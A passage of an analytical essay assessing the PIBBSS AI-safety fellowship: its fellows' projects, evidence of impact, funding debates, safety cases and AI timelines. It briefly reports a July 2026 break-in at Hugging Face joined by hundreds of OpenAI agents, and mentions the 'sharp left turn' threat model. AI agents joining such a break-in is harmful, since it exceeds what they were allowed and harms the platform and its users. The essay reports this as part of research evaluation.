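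The ranking is of little use today because it covers 2024 models playing one game, in societies where every agent ran on the same model. The method is more useful now, since a run cost about $10 at most and can reveal a slow breakdown of cooperation that a test of a single conversation would miss. PIBBSS and Longview Philanthropy funded Vallinder. In its review of the fellowship, PIBBSS described the project as "aligned with his existing trajectory", so the fellowship probably supported work he was already inclined to do.

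Newer models still do badly in groups, but apparently for different reasons. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

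Selfishness does not explain the gap well, because Opus 5 agents never cancelled or cut back another user's job without consent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Adding a team lead, with instructions to rank jobs by value, made teams of four and eight outperform the single agent.

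In another setting, agents arranged group orders and bookings for their users and often checked out before reading their teammates' messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with checkout blocked until the agent had read everything. In 73 per cent of those cases, Opus 5 honoured the request it had previously missed.

The Donor Game measures whether agents are willing to give, while these teams mostly needed someone to set priorities and agents that read their messages. A model could therefore do well in Vallinder's game and still be a poor teammate. But the 2026 teams had no successive generations in which agents could learn from successful predecessors. Vallinder's design could test whether teams would start appointing a leader on their own.

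### Liability for catastrophic risk

Most of the 2023 fellows studied natural systems, but Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law. Ammann and Nešić count Weil's move into AI work among that year's highlights, along with the fellowship's support for the resulting paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

Tort law allows people to sue whoever harmed them, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. This incentive fails if a catastrophe is too large for any company or insurer to cover, or leaves no courts to hear the case. Weil proposes two remedies. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove carelessness. Courts would also award punitive damages, on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. This would be a substantial change,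 because American courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

For example, suppose that deploying an AI system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of uninsurable harm. The expected cost is $100 million, which the developer can ignore because it would never pay. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss, a related accident small enough for a court to compensate the victims. If the court adds $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer can expect to pay $10 billion ÷ 100 = $100 million in such damages, which equals the expected cost it was ignoring. It would then be worth paying up to $50 million for a precaution that halves both risks.

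The precaution has to reduce both the near misses and the catastrophic risk. A developer that fixed only the fault behind the near misses would escape the damages and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. The court also needs a good estimate of a very small probability. If the chance of catastrophe were really 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $100 billion.

The developer may not have the money to pay. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected bill in this example is only $10 million, a tenth of what Weil's scheme requires. Weil would therefore make developers carry liability insurance. An insurer would charge more for a riskier system, so the developer would pay for the risk before anything went wrong.

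That reply is reasonable if insurers will cover such large sums and can judge the risks of a new kind of system. It doesn't help if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, because there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages. Weil's scheme is best suited to dangers that give some warning, and regulation would have to deal with the rest.

### Decision theory, sparse features and army ants

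Martín Soto, another 2023 fellow, worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Soto looked for an algorithm that extends this to logical facts, such as the answer to a calculation the agent hasn't finished. The resulting algorithm had many of the properties Soto wanted but lacked some important ones, and Soto mapped out which of the desired properties conflict.

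Matthew Clarke, a 2024 fellow with a background in biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many "features", only a few of which should be active at once. Clarke found that features do not occur independently, and that a minority of them appear together far more often than the rest. Shai and colleagues have since questioned a related assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that a network with enough room would give every concept its own separate direction.

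Matthew Lutz had studied how predatory army ants behave collectively, and he used the 2023 fellowship to ask what a group of language models might be able to do that a single, more powerful model could not. The project included a range of experiments, but the published summary reports no findings. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paliskara and colleagues cite the break-in as a case of serious harm from a multi-agent system.

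## Whether the programme works, and the dispute over basic research

PIBBSS can succeed if its fellows make progress on research, if they move into AI safety permanently, or if their mentors gain from working with them. Almost all the published evidence comes from people who ran the programme or took part in it.

### What organisers and mentors reported

PIBBSS reviewed each of its first three fellowships in public, but the *PIBBSS* index has no such review for 2025.

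| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research progress | Organisers: "interesting progress" by 6–10 of 20 fellows | Organisers: better than 2022, no count | 6 of 8 mentors rated outcomes 7/10 or higher |
| Career change | Organisers: significant counterfactual effect on 12 of 20 fellows | Organisers: better than 2022, no count | Individual cases, no count |
| Value to mentors | 8 of 10 called it an equal or better use of their time, including 6 who called it better | Quotations only | 8 of 9 at least somewhat likely to mentor again |

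The measures changed every year, so they can't show whether the programme improved. PIBBSS also chose not to discuss individual projects in the 2022 review, so outsiders couldn't check the count of 6 to 10. For 2023, Ammann and Nešić relied mostly on quotations. One mentor gave a fellow a 20 per cent chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment "before we all die". The most useful quotation is from 2024, when a mentor told PIBBSS that a fellow had produced "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability. That mentor at least compared the work with other work, and rated it above average but well short of outstanding.

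PIBBSS counted 12 of its 20 fellows in 2022 as counterfactual career changes, meaning changes that would not have happened without the programme. It did so on the grounds that many of the 12 had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. That shows the programme reached new people, but the organisers said only that "some" had changed their research or taken new jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund had wanted to find out whether fellows would stay in the field, and the organisers thought it was too early to tell. Four years on, PIBBSS could find out by tracing the 20 fellows, but it doesn't appear to have published such a follow-up.

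Current alumni figures are weak evidence of whether the programme works. On its home page in early 2026, PrincInt counted 73 "alumni placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". About that many people had ever completed the fellowship, so "placed" probably covers nearly all of them. Most fellows came from universities, and the figure doesn't separate those who changed course from those who went back to their old work.

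Individual cases are better evidence. Jan Kirchner, who now works at Anthropic, credits the programme with helping him move from neuroscience into alignment. Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist in the 2024 cohort, got a postdoctoral post at Oxford, which PIBBSS calls a direct result of the fellowship. Weil says the programme gave him his start in AI safety. These people know their own careers well, but they can only guess what they would have done without the programme, and PIBBSS chose whom to quote.

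The mentors' answers are encouraging but come from small groups. In 2022, 10 of the 14 mentors filled in the survey. If the other four had all been disappointed, the share who found it at least as good a use of their time would fall from 80 to 57 per cent. A funder can learn little about future mentors from the 2024 ratings. Even if the eight mentors who gave them were a random sample of possible mentors, a result of 6 out of 8 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 35 and 97 per cent. Mentors were also rating projects they had agreed to supervise and had often proposed themselves.

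None of the reviews has a comparison group. PIBBSS picks people who are able and already curious about AI risk, and some of them would have entered the field anyway. It could learn a lot by following up the applicants it narrowly rejected and comparing them with those it narrowly accepted.

Without such a comparison, it is hard to judge whether the fellowship is good value. PIBBSS told donors on the funding site Manifund that an extra fellow costs about $30,000. At the 2022 rates, that works out to about $50,000 for each fellow on whom the programme had a significant counterfactual effect, and $60,000 to $100,000 for each one who made interesting progress. The reviews don't include the size of those effects, so it is unclear whether this is cheap. PIBBSS did offer funders a fuller version of its 2024 report, so they may know more.

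### Which projects got somewhere

The most informative finding in any of the reviews is about where knowledge from other fields was easy to use. PIBBSS sorted its 2022 projects by the part of alignment they were aimed at:

| Aim | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 4 | About half of these nine gained momentum |
| Alignment of complex systems | 3 | (as above) |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | (as above) |
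| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | Some succeeded; mentors were less excited |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | Not reported |
| Experimental prosaic alignment | 2 | Not reported |

The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who works on decision theory already asks similar questions to someone in agent foundations, and needs only a little guidance towards the ones that matter for AI. An evolutionary biologist trying to explain something about deep learning has to build the mapping between the two almost from scratch. Fellows on the prosaic projects that did succeed tended to know some machine learning already. Five projects are weak evidence of a correlation, but the pattern fits what Ammann had said about epistemic translation, since someone who knows only one of the two systems can't tell whether a mapping between them is faithful.

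This is awkward for PIBBSS, because work on agent foundations and complex systems affects safety mostly indirectly, by helping people foresee how AI will behave. Outside knowledge was hardest to use in prosaic alignment, where it would have had the most direct effect because that work is closest to the systems companies are building.

A 2023 fellow came to a similar view from experience, telling Ammann and Nešić that some methods from computational neuroscience "might not translate to anything useful in interpretability". PIBBSS responded by teaching more machine learning, pairing theorists with engineers, and, for prosaic projects, favouring applicants who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS says its engineering help made Shai's experiments faster and better, so a specialist may not need to master machine learning when working with a colleague who has.

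### Too little published

After the first summer, the organisers were fairly happy with the research but admitted that it had produced too little that other people could read. They partly blamed academic incentives, because fellows who needed journal articles for their careers held work back for a paper when they could have posted it on a forum within weeks. Some projects were meant only to inform the mentor's research. PIBBSS also found that fellows with little research experience struggled, and said it would be less likely to accept people below graduate level.

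The project reports and the public symposium of 2023 were the main remedies. By 2024 PIBBSS was reporting more work ready to publish, though its fellows were also more senior.

A count at the end of the summer would also miss work that takes longer. Work on whether reinforcement learning can model learning across development began in the 2022 fellowship and appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024. A project on how agents learn social norms began in 2023 and appeared at a conference on multi-agent systems in 2024. When PIBBSS sought funding that year, it listed five papers, including those by Shai and Weil, from about 50 fellows and a handful of affiliates. The list was a selection, so the total is higher.

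The work that did appear received very uneven attention. The *PIBBSS* index lists LessWrong readers' scores for 30 posts connected with the programme. Shai's post on belief states has 437 points, 27 per cent of the total. Two others have just over 100, and the remaining 27 have fewer than 70 each. Many of those are job adverts and calls for applications, which rarely score well, but the post on Clarke's study of sparse autoencoders has only 36. Points measure attention rather than quality, and Weil's paper appeared elsewhere. Still, PIBBSS would expect this pattern if it is right that a few successes must make up for many failures.

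### Kidd's grant and the argument under it

Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), the second most popular post in the index with 116 points, explains his $25,000 grant to the programme. He made the grant through Manifund, which lets chosen individuals give away other people's money. Kidd helps run MATS, a larger programme that trains people for AI safety research under established mentors.

Kidd valued PIBBSS as a home for blue-sky research, meaning basic research with a low chance of success and no near-term application. He thought such work might be critical in bad scenarios. For example, developers might be unable to build an "alignment MVP", an AI just good enough to take over alignment research, or there might be a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. For the field as a whole, Kidd preferred MATS's mix of basic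 and applied work, but AI companies and MATS already covered the applied side.

He also thought PIBBSS could train "connectors", researchers who link theory to experiment and sometimes start new lines of work. Kidd estimated that this takes 12 to 24 months, longer than MATS, which lasts ten weeks with an optional four-month extension. The PIBBSS fellowship is also too short, at three months, so the argument supports the affiliate programme rather than the fellowship.

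Kidd cited the work of Shai, Soto and Weil as evidence of a good track record, but said he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts, such as PIBBSS itself. Austin Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, said he was generally deferring to Kidd, so the endorsement rests largely on trust in PIBBSS's judgment. Kidd hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows, and urged it to publish its methods. PIBBSS replied that alumni, mentors and board members read the applications, and that promising applicants then write research proposals as a trial. Clem von Stengel, who directed the 2024 fellowship, agreed that PIBBSS was not very good at seeking outside feedback on its priorities.

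Kidd's main fear was that PIBBSS would drift towards mainstream interpretability, where funding was easier to find. Ammann, by then on the board, replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the research from the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because their authors never had to state what they predicted for an experiment. She still wanted ambitious theory, but she wanted it to be testable against real systems and eventually to guide how people build them.

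Ammann described PIBBSS's role with "idea readiness levels", adapted from the scale engineers use to rate how close a technology is to practical use. An idea at levels 1 to 3 is barely formed. By levels 5 to 7 it has some evidence and other researchers are discussing it, so it can attract support elsewhere. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from the lower range to the higher one, because she knew of few other places that would. Her best example was computational mechanics, but she noted that it was already fairly mature when PIBBSS took it on. She didn't define each level, so nobody can yet count how many ideas have moved from the lower range to the higher one.

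Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had just mentored a fellow, thought 10 to 20 per cent of each cohort should do empirical work, about half of it in interpretability. He thought theorists would learn how real models behave and experimenters would pick up new ideas. He also expected PIBBSS to take people whom more selective programmes would reject, and thought interpretability needed their unusual backgrounds. Ammann favoured 10 to 15 per cent and said she would start to worry above 20. The 2024 cohort arguably exceeded both ranges, since at least three of its 12 members, or 25 per cent, ran experiments on language models.

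Lucas Teixeira, the research director, argued that PIBBSS was still doing blue-sky research, in the sense of developing new concepts without pressure for quick applications. He preferred testing ideas early on current models, as proxies for later AI, to following the traditional route from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. But he didn't want his own taste to decide the whole portfolio.

PrincInt has since moved partly in the direction Kidd feared. It set up an in-house division that applies statistical physics to interpretability, and PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* presents this work as a search for scientific foundations. The work is hardly mainstream, but PrincInt has also advertised for researchers to develop sparse autoencoders and similar tools. The fellowship has stayed broad, and *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026) invites people from linguistics,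 media studies and the humanities. It still has room for the "weird ideas" that Kidd wanted to protect, but it lasts only three months, and the longer posts lean towards mathematics and physics.

### Would anyone use the theory?

James Lucassen raised a different objection in the same discussion. He argued that alignment is much easier if AI improves gradually from human level to far beyond it, because developers can find and fix problems as they go, and that every prominent approach relies on this. He expected companies to keep using those easier methods even if better theory existed for the fast case. They would probably be fine if progress turned out to be gradual, but if it didn't, the theory would go unused and everyone would die. He thought this could change if strong early evidence of a fast takeoff made companies change plans, or if the theory yielded a method that was better even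 in the gradual case. He considered both unlikely, though perhaps still worth working on.

Kidd replied that the speed of takeoff mattered less to his case than how long AGI would take to arrive and whether there would be a sharp left turn. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, progress towards AGI stalls, leaving time to design highly reliable agents. In the second, developers build alignment MVPs, agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, and use the MVPs to work on aligning it. People could then use existing theory to check the AIs' work.

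Kidd first recommended blue-sky research as insurance in case AI couldn't do alignment research, but in the moratorium scenario its value depends on AI doing that research. The scenario also addresses only part of Lucassen's objection, because companies would have to agree to stop before the theory became useful.

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* (Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical way to get theory used. It starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. American regulators require nuclear reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can calculate this frequency because they understand the physics. Teixeira and colleagues argue that nobody can make an equally strong case for a very advanced AI, because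 the necessary science doesn't exist.

They suggest using the missing safety case to decide which basic research to do. Applied researchers would try to write one and find the steps they couldn't justify. Theorists would work on those gaps, and policymakers would learn what evidence to demand. Louis Pasteur is their model, because he studied microbes both to understand them and to prevent disease. They think agent foundations already aims at safety but needs translating before applied researchers can follow it. Fields such as neuroscience often need someone to find the right specialists and introduce them to the problem, which is roughly PIBBSS's job.

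The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has put a similar idea into practice. It breaks broad safety claims into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel, with both proofs and experiments (Pfau 2025, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*). This shows that theorists and experimenters can share a list of problems, but not that PIBBSS's proposal influenced the team.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose view appears in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* (2026), worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe. That is a serious problem when a company wants permission to release a model, but less so here, because a theorist looking for gaps has an incentive to find them. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have little effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. If so, Lucassen's objection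 still stands. Teixeira and colleagues left the details of the safety cases for later work, so researchers can't yet judge whether the method leads to better problems than curiosity does.

### Long shots when AI is moving fast

A long stall in AI progress looks much less likely now than when Kidd gave the grant in 2024. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who until recently expected a longer wait, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. On that schedule, someone who starts training as a connector today might finish only a year or two before AI catches up.

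But forecasters still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50. For a research project that needs until 2029 to pay off, raising the chance of an explosion from 20 to 60 per cent would halve the chance of finishing in time, from 80 to 40 per cent. That is a large loss, but it does not rule out research that was always unlikely to succeed. If Lucassen is right that companies would almost certainly ignore the results, that matters more than the timeline.

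Kidd's moratorium scenario has also gained support. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. If governments or companies agreed, theorists would have more time and their work would have a clear use.

AI has made some kinds of theoretical work much faster. Patel notes that an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can yet ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this hardly matters for making AI more capable, because a company can measure whether a new idea makes training more efficient.

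Alignment is different, since researchers still disagree about how to define some of the properties they want. Before Soto could map which desirable properties of a decision theory conflict, someone had to choose the properties and state them precisely. AI could now do much of the proving. Deciding whether a formal definition of, say, corrigibility captures what people care about is harder, and philosophers and biologists may be able to help. This makes PIBBSS's conceptual work more useful for now, though the advantage will shrink if AI also learns to pose good questions.

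More organisations also do this kind of work now than in 2024. RESI, the new Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, brings in researchers from cryptography and other fields to define safety precisely and prove which guarantees are possible. This weakens Kidd's claim that other institutions neglect this kind of research, at least for the mathematical part. The claim holds up better for research by the biologists, linguists and philosophers whom the fellowship still recruits.
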